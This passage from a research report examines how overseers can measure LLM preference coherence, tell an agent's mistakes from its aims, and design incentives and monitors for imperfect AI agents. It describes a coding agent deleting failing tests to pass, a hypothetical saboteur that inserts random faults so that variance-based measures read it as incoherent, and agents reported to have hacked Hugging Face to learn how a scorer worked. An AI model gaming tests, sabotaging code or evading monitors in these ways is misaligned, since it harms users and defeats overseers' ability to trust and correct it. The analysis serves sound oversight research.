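Suppose Ministral 3 (8B) must choose between a safe portfolio, with a return of 2 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and a risky one, with a return of 18 per cent and a standard deviation of 55 per cent. The utilities fitted to the model under the original phrasing imply that it would take the risky portfolio 11 per cent of the time, while those fitted under either of the other two phrasings imply 55 per cent. An overseer who measured the model's caution with only the original phrasing would greatly underestimate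 how often it would take the risky portfolio under the others.

Assigning a model a role can make it less coherent. According to Andrews, Wen (2025) found that telling models to act as specialists, such as economists or biotechnology experts, substantially lowered their compliance with GARP. If a product's instructions assign it a role, a test without that role may therefore overstate how coherent the product will be.

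Tak and colleagues told models to pretend that they felt an emotion and, separately, added a signal for the emotion to the models' internal activity. The models' compliance with the axioms fell only modestly, but their preferences changed a lot. Without an emotion, Qwen3 (4B) with reasoning gambled almost exactly when the gamble was worth more on average than the certain payment. When the prompt described even mild fear, it never gambled, and when the prompt described anger, it gambled more, even at unfavourable odds. The internal signal had smaller effects, and the model still responded to the size of the payoffs.

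A model may pass a coherence test under each of two prompts and still have different preferences under each. If it passes under one prompt, an overseer learns that some utility function fits its choices under that prompt, but not that the same function will fit when a user writes a different one.

### Why the findings differ

The near-perfect results come mostly from easy tasks. Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in four areas (risk, time, sharing with others, and food) and found average CCEI scores above 0.997, higher than people's. This result is now mainly of historical interest, and the task was simple: each question involved only two goods, and there were relatively few budgets. Andrews notes that the tests had enough power for their purpose, but expects richer choices to reveal more violations.

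A test made up of clear choices will find few faults, so the same models could look almost rational or thoroughly confused depending on the mix of choices. In the portfolio experiment, an option's position decided none of the choices with a clearly better option and 42 per cent of those between equally good ones. If 90 per cent of a test's choices have a clearly better option and the rest are between equally good ones, position decides about 4 per cent of the answers. If the proportions are reversed, it decides about 38 per cent.

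Researchers define completeness in different ways. Buchanan and Foster call a model complete if it answers with one of the letters offered, and Gemma 4 scores a perfect 1.000 on this measure. Tak and colleagues require a model to make the same choice when the order of the two options is reversed. By that standard, Gemma 4 would fail on about 36 per cent of the pairs of equally good options, unless indifference were one of the available answers.

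*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the broadest definition of rationality. It combines questionnaires, reasoning problems and games from six fields, and compares models with people. Stronger models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 did better than people on many tests of bias, but most models did worse in games. Some scores rely on models' reports about themselves. All the models rated themselves as more rational decision-makers than people rate themselves, but this is little evidence that they are. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that models may also have been trained on the answers, because the questionnaires are well known. The overall score combines too many different measures for an overseer to judge from it whether a model's choices fit one utility function.

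The sampling method can create a violation or hide one. Suppose a model assigns a 51 per cent probability to choosing the first of two identical portfolios. At a temperature of 1, it would get a nearly perfect score of 0.98 in the portfolio experiment. At a temperature of 0, the setting that Tak and colleagues used, it would always choose the first portfolio. Suppose another model assigns a 60 per cent probability to choosing one particular portfolio, whatever the order. At a temperature of 0, it would always make the same choice in both orders. At a temperature of 1, if it answered once in each order, the two answers would agree only 52 per cent of the time.

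Newer models seem to make fewer errors of some kinds. Andrews cites Hagendorff and colleagues (2023), who found smaller departures from rational choice in later generations. But a model's age cannot explain the whole pattern. GPT-3.5 came close to a perfect score on simple budgets in 2023, while Claude 4.5 Haiku's choices among portfolios formed cycles three years later.

None of the coherence scores above comes from a leading 2026 model that reasons before it answers, so the evidence on the strongest current models is thin. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, the newest proprietary model in the portfolio experiment, had to answer without reasoning. The models that Tak and colleagues describe in most detail are small open-weight ones, and Zhou and colleagues mainly tested models from the time of GPT-4 and Llama 2. The trends with size and reasoning suggest that a leading reasoning model would do better, but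 the results on position and wording are a reason to test this before relying on it.

### From answers to actions

An overseer wants to know what a system will do, but most of these tests record only which option it names. Buchanan and Foster claim only to measure the preference a model has before it reasons. They leave open whether that preference lasts through longer reasoning, fuller instructions or choices about anything other than portfolios. Their small test of reasoning suggests that it may not. When Llama 3.1 (8B) explained itself before choosing, its fitted risk aversion fell by almost half.

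A model's stated attitudes can also be a poor guide to the choices it makes within a questionnaire. Zhou and colleagues found that models rated many activities as very risky, but often did not show the same caution when asked whether they would take part. Both types of answer were hypothetical, so this does not show how an agent would behave with real money.

Questionnaires could overstate or understate the errors a model makes as an agent. An agent may have more time to reason and may be able to check its calculations, which should help it avoid plainly bad options. But it has to find its own options, and a search tool or a supplier may decide how they are ordered and described. It may also make hundreds of choices with no record of the earlier ones. Preference cycles that seem negligibly rare in a questionnaire could then cost real money, particularly if someone the agent trades with is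 looking for them.

Models avoid an option when a better one is offered alongside it and the question states the relevant facts, and this is the finding most likely to carry over from tests to other tasks. Exact figures for a model's attitude to risk or the value it places on an outcome are the least likely to carry over, so an overseer who needs such a figure should measure it in the task itself. With the purchasing agent, for example, she could run the same purchase many times, varying the order of the suppliers and the wording of the instructions, and count how often the agent buys something different.

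## Telling a mistake from an aim

Suppose an overseer asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes a test the program kept failing. It may have done so by accident, for example by mistyping a command. It may have been unable to repair the program. Or it may have deleted the test on purpose, because that was the quickest way to a good score.

The right response depends on which of these happened. The overseer can limit the damage from slips by requiring approval before the agent deletes anything. If the agent lacks ability, she can train it further or give it easier tasks. If it acted on purpose, she has to change its incentives or its aims, and she should worry about what else it will do for a good score. Coherence tests don't help her here, because an agent that always deletes failing tests is as consistent as one that never does. (The coding agent and the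 calculations in this section are original to this report unless a source is named.)

### One behaviour, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot tell an agent's mistakes from its aims by its behaviour alone. They were studying how an AI system could learn what people want by watching them, but their proof uses nothing specific to people, so it also applies to an overseer who watches an AI system.

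An agent can be described in three parts. Its policy π specifies what it does in every situation. Its reward function R gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. Its planner p turns the reward function into a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill, habits and biases. An explanation of the agent's behaviour is a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π. The overseer sees π and wants to know p and R.

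For every policy and every reward function, some planner connects the two, if only the planner that produces this policy whatever the reward. Watching the agent therefore rules out no aim at all. Suppose the coding agent deletes any test that fails and submits the program once all remaining tests pass. Three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for what the agent does | Reward for anything else | How the agent chooses |
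|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | It takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | It takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | It deletes failing tests and submits passing programs, whatever the reward |

In the first explanation, the agent aims to delete failing tests and never makes a mistake. In the second, it aims to avoid deleting them but always chooses the worst option for that aim. In the third, it has no aim, so nothing it does can be a mistake. None of the three allows for an agent that makes occasional mistakes.

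More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. This makes the problem worse than two older ones in the same field. The first is that an observer cannot tell whether an agent values everything twice as much, which is harmless because doubling every value changes no choices. The second is that she may be unable to separate two aims in one environment, but she can watch the agent in others.

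A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes the explanation out. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who has an explanation can recover the policy by running the planner on the reward function, which takes only a short extra instruction. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the policy.
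2. Each of the three explanations in the table can be built from the policy with another short instruction, such as "give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else".
3. All three are therefore close to the shortest explanation possible.

They also show that every explanation has an opposite of about the same length, which we can get by reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner reverse the signs back before it chooses. For example, "the agent wants working programs and is fairly good at getting them" is about as simple as "the agent wants broken programs and is so bad at getting them that it usually produces working ones", so we can't decide between the two by preferring the simpler explanation.

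A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and someone could invent a language in which the right explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. This assumption seems mild.

They also conjecture that the right explanation is longer than the three in the table, because it would have to describe each of the agent's biases exactly. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity would favour a wrong explanation, and even if it is false, that preference could not distinguish the right explanation from its opposite.

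### What could settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to make assumptions about aims or errors that she cannot learn from behaviour. They argue that people must already do this, because people often agree on whether somebody has made a mistake.

The usual assumption is a logit response, in which an agent chooses better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the anti-rational explanation, but it can also lead an overseer to mistake a lack of ability for an aim. Suppose the coding agent deletes the failing test in 90 of 100 runs and repairs the program in the other 10. With a precision of λ, odds of nine to one imply that deleting the test is worth about 2.2/λ more to the agent than repairing the program. Yet the agent may have tried to repair the program every time and succeeded only ten times.

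Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues on telling mistakes from aims in people, whose errors are often systematic. Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. This method works if the researcher's list of possible biases includes the right one.

An overseer can also check ability directly by giving the coding agent a working repair and running the task another 100 times. If the agent still deletes the test in about 90 runs, a lack of ability was probably not the reason. If it uses the repair, a lack of ability becomes the natural explanation. This check also assumes that the agent's aims stay the same when a repair is available. Most people would grant that, although an agent that took the repair as a sign it was being tested might behave better than usual.

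Evidence from inside the system could help because the theorem covers only behaviour. Researchers might be able to see whether a system calculates a value for each option and takes the highest, or follows a list of habits. They could also change one of the values and check whether the choice changes. Telling the rational explanation from the anti-rational one would be harder. If a number inside the system is always highest for the option it takes, that number could measure how much the system wants the option or how much it wants to avoid it. To decide between them, researchers would need to know what else the number does, for example whether it rises when the system succeeds at a task.

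A different reply comes from interpretationism, the view in the philosophy of mind that an agent has whatever beliefs and desires the best overall interpretation of its behaviour includes. Interpreters follow a principle of charity, associated with the philosopher Donald Davidson, and favour interpretations on which the agent is mostly reasonable. This excludes the anti-rational explanation, and on this view there is no further hidden fact about the agent's beliefs and desires for the interpreter to miss.

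It is hard to know how charitably to interpret systems that are only nearly rational. In the portfolio experiment described earlier, two models almost always chose the same letter when both letters stood for the same portfolio. An interpreter who insisted on making every choice reasonable would have to conclude that the models preferred that letter. A less charitable interpreter would call it a habit, which seems right. But she could also dismiss the deleted test as a habit, and being wrong about that would matter much more.

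For some decisions, an overseer may not need to know whether a system's errors come from its beliefs or its aims. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when a person should let an AI system decide for her if she is unsure about both its beliefs and its aims. In one example, she will be offered a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and she puts the chance of rain at 50 per cent. The system's estimate will be either 60 or 40 per cent. She is certain that the system is underconfident, meaning that it will rain if the estimate is 60 and stay dry if the estimate is 40.

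At a price of 0.50, she expects to gain nothing by deciding herself and 0.25 by letting the system decide, because it buys the ticket only when rain is coming. At a price of 0.90, the system refuses the ticket even when rain is coming. She would have refused it too, so she loses nothing by delegating, even though she can call the refusal a mistake. She should let the system decide whatever the ticket's price.

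This works because the choice is narrow and she knows how the system's forecasts relate to the weather. Herrmann and colleagues prove that she should hand over every possible decision only if learning the system's beliefs and aims would lead her to agree with all its preferences. Their proof assumes that both sides maximise expected utility, which they acknowledge neural networks rarely do. An overseer with a good record of a system's results on one kind of task can therefore oversee it on that kind of task without explaining its errors, but she needs the explanation to predict what the system will do in a new setting.

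### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

One clue to the cause of an error is whether it recurs when the system repeats the task. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this idea to ask whether advanced AI systems are more likely to fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal.

They run the same model on the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

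Error = Bias² + Variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how far individual runs scatter around that average. **Error-incoherence** is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all questions:

Error-incoherence = Σ Variance / Σ Error.

It is 0 if the model makes the same errors every time, and it approaches 1 as the errors become entirely inconsistent.

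For example, suppose two models each answer 100 true-or-false questions and are wrong 20 per cent of the time. The random model has a 20 per cent chance of getting each question wrong. The consistent model always gets the same 20 questions wrong and the rest right. In the table, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the formula is the one Hägele and colleagues use for tests of computer code.

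| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Error of a majority of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random model | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 5.8% |
| Consistent model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

With this formula, error-incoherence is the chance that a second run will get right what the first run got wrong. The random model scores 0.8 because a second run has an 80 per cent chance of being right.

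The last column shows why the difference matters to an overseer. If she takes the majority answer from five independent runs, the random model is wrong only when at least three runs are wrong, which happens 5.8 per cent of the time. The consistent model gives the same wrong answer in all five runs, so its error rate stays at 20 per cent. Voting can also make random errors more frequent. If a model has a 60 per cent chance of being wrong on each run, the majority of five is wrong 68 per cent of the time.

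### What Hägele and colleagues tested

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on four kinds of task:

- **Exam questions:** multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge.
- **Programming:** 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, scored by which automatic tests the model's code passes.
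- **Safety questions:** questions about the model's own attitudes, for example whether it would accept changes to its training goals. The researchers asked them with and without multiple-choice answers.
- **A synthetic task:** small models, trained for this study, that imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step.

The researchers generally collected at least 30 samples per question. For the exams, they ran each question three times with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt. A check with 100 samples showed that the averages over all questions settled after about 30 samples, though the figures for a single question may need more. An overseer investigating a particular failure should therefore expect to run the task more than 30 times.

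On the exams, they measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probability distributions. They also asked the three proprietary models to give a probability for each answer, so a model could express doubt without changing its answer from run to run. Other measures of error gave similar results.

### Longer reasoning, larger models and repeated runs

When Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them, or how many actions it took, error-incoherence rose with length for every model and kind of task. They call this their most robust finding in their summary of the study.

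Models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. They split the runs at the median length and found much higher error-incoherence in the longer half, even though the two halves were about equally accurate. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split the runs by number of actions.

Deliberately giving models larger reasoning budgets, by contrast, improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that a larger budget gives a model more chances to go back and correct itself, but they couldn't confirm this because the companies don't publish how the budgets work.

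Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU, and on easy questions their remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 did not show the rise on hard MMLU questions. In the synthetic task, bias fell much faster than variance as models grew, so variance made up a growing share of their error.

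The paper also includes an earlier survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent. The survey reflects the impressions of 11 people and adds little to the experiments.

To test repeated runs, the researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same, as the theory predicts. The researchers note that averaging repeated runs is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because nobody can undo its first attempt. An overseer could still have an agent draft a plan several times and compare the drafts before the agent acts.

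### What the split leaves open

The study's original wording caused some of the criticism. Hägele and colleagues first called their measure "incoherence". One of them later conceded, in a reply to RobertM's LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, that the word had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. They then changed the term. Error-incoherence has little to do with coherence in the sense of fitting a single utility function, since a model can have stable preferences and still get different sums wrong on different days.

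A commenter on the same post called the rise with length trivial, because harder tasks produce more mistakes. But more mistakes do not automatically raise error-incoherence. If the random model in the table were wrong 40 per cent of the time instead of 20, its score would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. A rise means a second run is more likely to correct an error.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* raises a better objection. Even within a single question, a long chain of reasoning may justify more of the possible answers than a short one. The difference between long and short runs would then reflect the questions rather than the models, and the experiment cannot rule this out. An overseer can still use the correlation to predict which failures will recur, but she shouldn't assume that cutting the reasoning short would make a model's errors more consistent.

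The claim about size is weaker. As RobertM points out, Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest group. One of the researchers replied that incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of their three settings. But those two are the survey and the synthetic task, neither of which tests an ordinary language model on ordinary work. The study gives an overseer no good reason to expect larger models' errors to be more or less consistent overall.

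Consistency does not show why an error happened, which is the most serious problem for telling mistakes from aims. Bias exists only relative to a target that somebody has set, such as the right answer to an exam question. A model has high bias whether it always gives the same wrong answer because it misunderstands the chemistry or always withholds an answer it knows. RobertM makes this point about the synthetic task, where the small models' bias plainly came from a lack of ability.

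Variable errors can also come from a steady aim. Another commenter notes that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, and the measure would count this as variance. Suppose a model wants to sabotage its user's code without getting caught, so it inserts a fault in a random 5 per cent of runs on each task and otherwise does perfect work. A second run would be free of the fault 95 per cent of the time, so the model's error-incoherence is 0.95, which makes it look almost entirely like a hot mess.

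Hägele and colleagues could reply that deliberate randomising is a special case. One of them argues that a deceptive model would normally show up as bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome its developers did not want. He also thinks inconsistent errors are more reassuring than consistent ones, because any unwanted goal would then be less likely to persist across copies of a model and over time. These arguments are reasonable, but exam questions give a model little reason to pursue a goal of its own, so variable mistakes on them are weak evidence about what it would do if it had such a reason. Even a commenter who defended the study called it "extremely weak evidence" for expecting confusion rather than scheming from far more capable systems.

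The researchers also say their results do not cover badly chosen training goals. They divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what its training rewarded and what its developers intended. They think the second gap was negligible in their tasks, but they worry that where it is large, it would come to dominate the error as models become more capable. The coding agent that deletes failing tests may be an example of this second gap, if its training rewarded passing tests and never penalised deleting them.

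Variance may also have several causes that call for different remedies. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, proposes a way to separate these causes when an agent does something harmful late in a long task. The tester first repeats the relevant instruction just before the decision. If the agent then behaves well, it had lost track of the instruction. Next, the tester gives the agent a way to ask for more information. If it asks and then avoids the harm, it had failed to look for information it needed. Only failures that persist after both changes count as evidence about the agent's values. The post predicts that few will persist but reports no results. An overseer could try the first step on the coding agent by reminding it, just before it edits the tests, that it must not delete any.

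Some recent evidence suggests steady pursuit of a goal. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents worked together for several days in July 2026 to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that the aim they stated most often in their reasoning was to learn how an automatic scorer judged their work.

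These agents could communicate, and one model accounted for most of the activity, so they were far from 700 independent runs. The investigators also had to infer the agents' aims largely from the reasoning the agents wrote down. Still, so much joint effort would be hard to explain as unrelated mistakes. The agents apparently aimed to get a good score by cheating, which fits the researchers' advice to worry relatively more about goals that training rewards by mistake, but not their suggestion that future failures may look more like industrial accidents.

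## Incentives for an agent that only nearly best-responds

As the earlier table of careful work, shortcuts and bluffs showed, the commitments that benefit an overseer most leave the least room for error. The very best one often leaves none. In that table, she does best by checking exactly half the time. Careful work and the shortcut then both give the system an expected payoff of 2. She gets 4.5 if it works carefully but only 1.5 if it takes the shortcut. (Calculations in this section are original to this report unless they come from a named source.)

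When a system is indifferent between careful work and a shortcut, the standard definition of a Stackelberg equilibrium assumes it chooses whichever the overseer, who moves first, prefers. This assumption is harmless if the system is a perfect maximiser, because the overseer can check 50.1 per cent of the time and make careful work strictly better for the system. But a system that accepts any option within even 0.01 of the best payoff may still take the shortcut.

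### Adding a margin

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) studies a leader who commits first and a follower who may take any option that gives it a payoff less than δ below its best. Gan, Han and colleagues assume the follower takes whichever of these options is worst for the leader. The analysis is the same whether the leader misjudged the follower's payoffs, the follower misread the commitment, or the follower failed to find its best response.

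How much payoff the leader gives up to protect herself depends on the inducibility gap, Δ. For each of the follower's options, some commitment by the leader makes that option best by the widest margin, and Δ is the smallest of these margins. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and δ is below Δ, the leader can secure at least the payoff she would get with a perfect follower, minus δ/Δ. Once δ reaches Δ, her payoff can drop abruptly.

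In the proof, the leader mixes her optimal commitment with the one that most strongly favours the option she wants the follower to choose, giving the second a weight of δ/Δ. In the table, always checking makes careful work worth 1 more to the agent than its next-best option. For a δ of 0.1, the overseer puts a weight of 90 per cent on checking half the time and 10 per cent on always checking. This gives the earlier checking rate of 55 per cent and payoff of 4.45, which is 0.05 less than the ideal. Strictly, Δ is zero in this game because bluffing is never better than the shortcut, but the method requires a margin only for the option the leader wants.

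Skipping the adjustment can reduce the payoff substantially. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which the ordinary optimal commitment does worse than the robust one by a quarter of the payoff range. They also prove that finding the best robust commitment is NP-hard in general, so no fast method is likely to exist for large games. The search is manageable when the follower has only a few options, and the recipe gives a safe commitment without it.

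As in the audit example, the overseer needs a larger margin for noise than for tolerance. The table shows the overseer's payoff against a perfect system, a system with δ = 0.1 that chooses the response within its tolerance that is worst for the overseer, and a logit system with λ = 5.

| Share of work checked | Perfect system | Tolerance of 0.1 | Logit, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.50 | 1.50 | 2.86 |
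| 55% | 4.45 | 4.45 | 3.23 |
| 84% | 4.16 | 4.16 | 4.06 |

The best checking rate against the noisy system is about 84 per cent. An overseer who checks at that rate loses only 0.29 more than necessary if the system has a small tolerance instead, whereas one who checks 55 per cent of the time loses 0.83 more than necessary if the system is noisy. An overseer who doesn't know which kind of error to expect should therefore prefer the larger margin.

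### Agents that are still learning

A system in training usually makes more mistakes early on than later, so it has no fixed tolerance. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) designs commitments for such agents. In its example, a drug company designs a trial and a regulator then approves or rejects the drug. The company wants approvals, and the regulator wants to approve only good drugs. If one drug in three is good, the company does best with a trial that passes every good drug and half of the bad ones. A drug that passes then has a 50 per cent chance of being good, which leaves the regulator indifferent between approving and rejecting it. The company is relying on the regulator to approve every drug that passes, which is two thirds of all drugs.

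If the regulator rejects when indifferent, the company gets no approvals. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the regulator and it may ignore gains smaller than 0.1. The company can then pass only about 41 per cent of bad drugs, and approvals fall to about 61 per cent.

In the repeated game, neither side needs to know the share of good drugs in advance. Camara and colleagues assume instead that the agent ends up with low regret, meaning that it could not have earned much more on average by consistently replacing one response with another. Their version of regret also holds the agent to using any private information that its behaviour under other policies would reveal. The company forecasts each drug's quality from past results and picks the policy that does best against an agent with a tolerance of ε. Its own regret is then at most roughly

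O(ε) + (1/ε) × (O(agent's regret) + forecasting and approximation errors).

The first term is the loss from the margin itself. The second grows as the margin shrinks, because an agent with a small average loss can still make large mistakes in some rounds. If its average loss is 0.01, it can lose more than 0.1 in at most 10 per cent of rounds, but more than 0.02 in as many as half. Ignoring constants and the other errors, the best margin is the square root of the agent's regret. Training that cuts the agent's regret to a hundredth therefore cuts the overseer's bound only to a tenth.

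The policy in this scheme depends on past states but not on the agent's past responses. If it depended on those responses, the agent might benefit from a deliberate mistake that led to an easier policy later. An overseer who relaxes her checks on systems with a good record gives up this protection.

The guarantee is also slow to take effect. One part of the forecasting error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the agent may know more than the overseer, part of the overseer's loss can remain however long they interact. *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (2023) adds that the method is reasonable only when there are very few possible states, and that it needs further assumptions that seldom hold.

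### Making the best response easy to see

Margins help only if the system can work out which option is best. People often can't, even when one option is best whatever anyone else does. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidders can never do better than to bid what the item is worth to them. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* that in experiments the economist Shengwu Li published in 2017, only about half of the play followed this strategy and about 40 per cent of bids were too high.

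Li's theory explains why the best bid is hard to see. Suppose an item is worth $30 to a bidder. If she bids $30, she may lose and get nothing. If she bids $40, she may win against very low bids and gain almost $30. To see that $40 is never better, she has to compare the two bids for each set of rival bids. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises and she only decides whether to stay in. If she leaves at $20, she gets nothing, so she can't do worse by staying until $30.

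Li calls a strategy **obviously dominant** if, at any point where the agent could first depart from it, the worst outcome of following it is at least as good as the best outcome of departing. A mechanism is **obviously strategy-proof** if every agent has such a strategy.

*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested this idea on language models. Three copies of a model bid against one another for an item worth between $0 and $49 to each. The table shows how far the average bid was from the item's value.

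| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

The clock helped every model, although Gemini improved only a little. Unlike people, the models bid too low. Their most common written plan was to bid slightly below the item's value to keep a profit, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o's average bid was between 82 and 88 per cent of the value whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. This looks more like a strategy carried over from another kind of auction than noise in weighing payoffs, so larger payoffs might not correct it.

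Explaining the rules better also helped. When the prompt stated that a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what it pays, the average size of the error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Setting out the possible outcomes reduced it to $1.29. Neither gain is quite significant at the 5 per cent level after a correction for all 20 prompts in the study. Asking the models to think about their rivals' bids increased the error from $3.16 to $3.93. None of the 600 plans that models wrote after the first explanation repeated its point, so an overseer should judge such an explanation by how the system then acts rather than by the plans it writes.

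Zhu and colleagues chose models that still made mistakes, and note that more capable ones already bid almost truthfully. In Shah and colleagues' sealed-bid auctions with private values, GPT-5-mini's average error was below 1.4 per cent of the theoretical bid. But second-price auctions are a textbook case, unlike a company's new reward scheme. Models can also fail unexpectedly in simple formats. In the clock auctions, GPT-5-mini stated the right strategy but never completed the price-by-price procedure. In an obviously strategy-proof procedure for assigning school places, Claude 3.5 Haiku got 16 of 194 questions wrong.

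The same criterion applies to the table of careful work, shortcuts and bluffs. Announcing a 55 per cent chance of a check does not make careful work obviously dominant, because its worst outcome is 2 and the best outcome of a shortcut is 3. Adding the earlier bonus for passing an automatic test does make it obviously dominant. A bonus of 1.1 is enough, because careful work then always gives the system 3.1. The overseer keeps 3.9 instead of 4.45. Careful work must always pass the test, or its worst outcome falls back to 2.

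Obvious dominance isn't always available. Zhu and colleagues note that the standard school-assignment procedure has no obviously strategy-proof version for some ways of ranking pupils. With a single item for sale, the ascending auction gives it to the bidder who values it most. *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2023) examines how much of that efficiency obviously strategy-proof mechanisms can achieve with several items.

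### A weak monitor and a menu of rewards

An overseer may be unable to set a strong AI system's rewards herself because she doesn't know its goals. Bergemann and colleagues consider delegating this to a weaker AI monitor, which may have its own bias. In their model, a strong agent observes a state θ, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and takes an action a. The human's ideal action is θ, and her loss is (a − θ)². The agent has a bias b, so its ideal action is θ + b. The monitor knows b but not θ, and its ideal action is θ + w.

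Giving the monitor more power can help or hurt. The table applies their formulas to a monitor with w = 0.1.

| What the monitor may do | Human's loss if b = 0 | Human's loss if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent act, or impose the action ½ | 0 | 0.090 |
| Limit the agent to a range of actions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set any reward | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that can set any reward replaces the agent's bias with its own. The human can prevent this by restricting the monitor to a menu. The monitor reports a bias b̂, and the agent gets a reward of −2b̂a for any action a between 0 and 1, which cancels a bias of exactly b̂. The menu also allows two extreme actions, for example 1.8 and −0.8, which earn an additional 0.64. It forbids all other actions.

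With this reward, the agent's target is θ + b − b̂. It takes the target action if the target lies between 0 and 1, takes 1.8 if the target is above 1, and takes −0.8 if the target is below 0. After an honest report, the target is θ, and the agent has no reason to take either extreme. After a false report, the agent takes an extreme in some states, which hurts the monitor as well as the human.

| Report of a monitor with w = 0.1 | Monitor's loss | Human's loss |
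|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.010 | 0 |
| Too low by 0.1, no extremes on the menu | 0.0003 | 0.009 |
| Too low by 0.1, extremes on the menu | 0.056 | 0.081 |

The monitor would gain by lying without the extremes, but adding them makes honesty its best choice. Proposition 10 in the paper shows that, in general, the monitor always reports honestly and the human loses nothing if the size of the monitor's bias is at most w̄ and the upper extreme is above 1 + w̄ + √(w̄² + 2w̄). An upper extreme of 1.8 satisfies this condition for biases below about 0.178.

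The proof assumes that the monitor knows b exactly and that the agent best-responds exactly. If either assumption is relaxed, the extremes can lead to large losses, again by this report's own calculation. A monitor that infers the agent's bias from the agent's written reasoning could honestly underestimate it by 0.1, and the human would then lose 0.081, the same as from a lie. Even with an error of 0.01, the human would lose about 0.007, compared with 0.0001 on a menu without the extremes.

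The agent's own tolerance causes a similar problem. Suppose the monitor is honest and the state is 0.95. The agent's best action is 0.95, but 1.8 is worse for it by only 0.85² − 0.64 = 0.0825. An agent with an ε of 0.0825 may therefore take 1.8 whenever the state is above 0.95, and −0.8 whenever it is below 0.05. These actions alone could raise the human's loss from 0 to as much as 0.068. When the state is between 0.05 and 0.95, the same tolerance would also let the agent miss it by up to 0.29. Together, these errors could raise the human's loss to as much as 0.142, compared with 0.0825 with an honest monitor and no extreme actions.

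For this monitor, the extremes spare the human only the 0.009 loss that its lie would have caused. They could cause a larger loss once ε exceeds about 0.012. Slips are worse. If the agent takes 1.8 by mistake in 1 per cent of cases, whatever the state, the human loses an additional 0.018 on average. Economists have met similar problems with schemes that rely on what players would do in situations that should never arise. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) lists the fragility of schemes based on perfect equilibria among the main results of its field.

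### Two agents that correct each other

Bergemann and colleagues also show how two strong agents with opposite biases can discipline each other. Both see the state and act, and each agent's reward depends on the difference between their actions. The human doesn't know the biases but knows how one determines the other, so she can design rewards that use the difference to correct both agents. A parameter η controls the size of this difference in equilibrium, and the human's loss approaches zero as η does.

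This result is also fragile. Suppose the biases are 0.2 and −0.2, and each agent has an ε of 0.001.

| η | Human's loss with perfect agents | Largest loss with ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect on rewards) | 0.080 | 0.107 |
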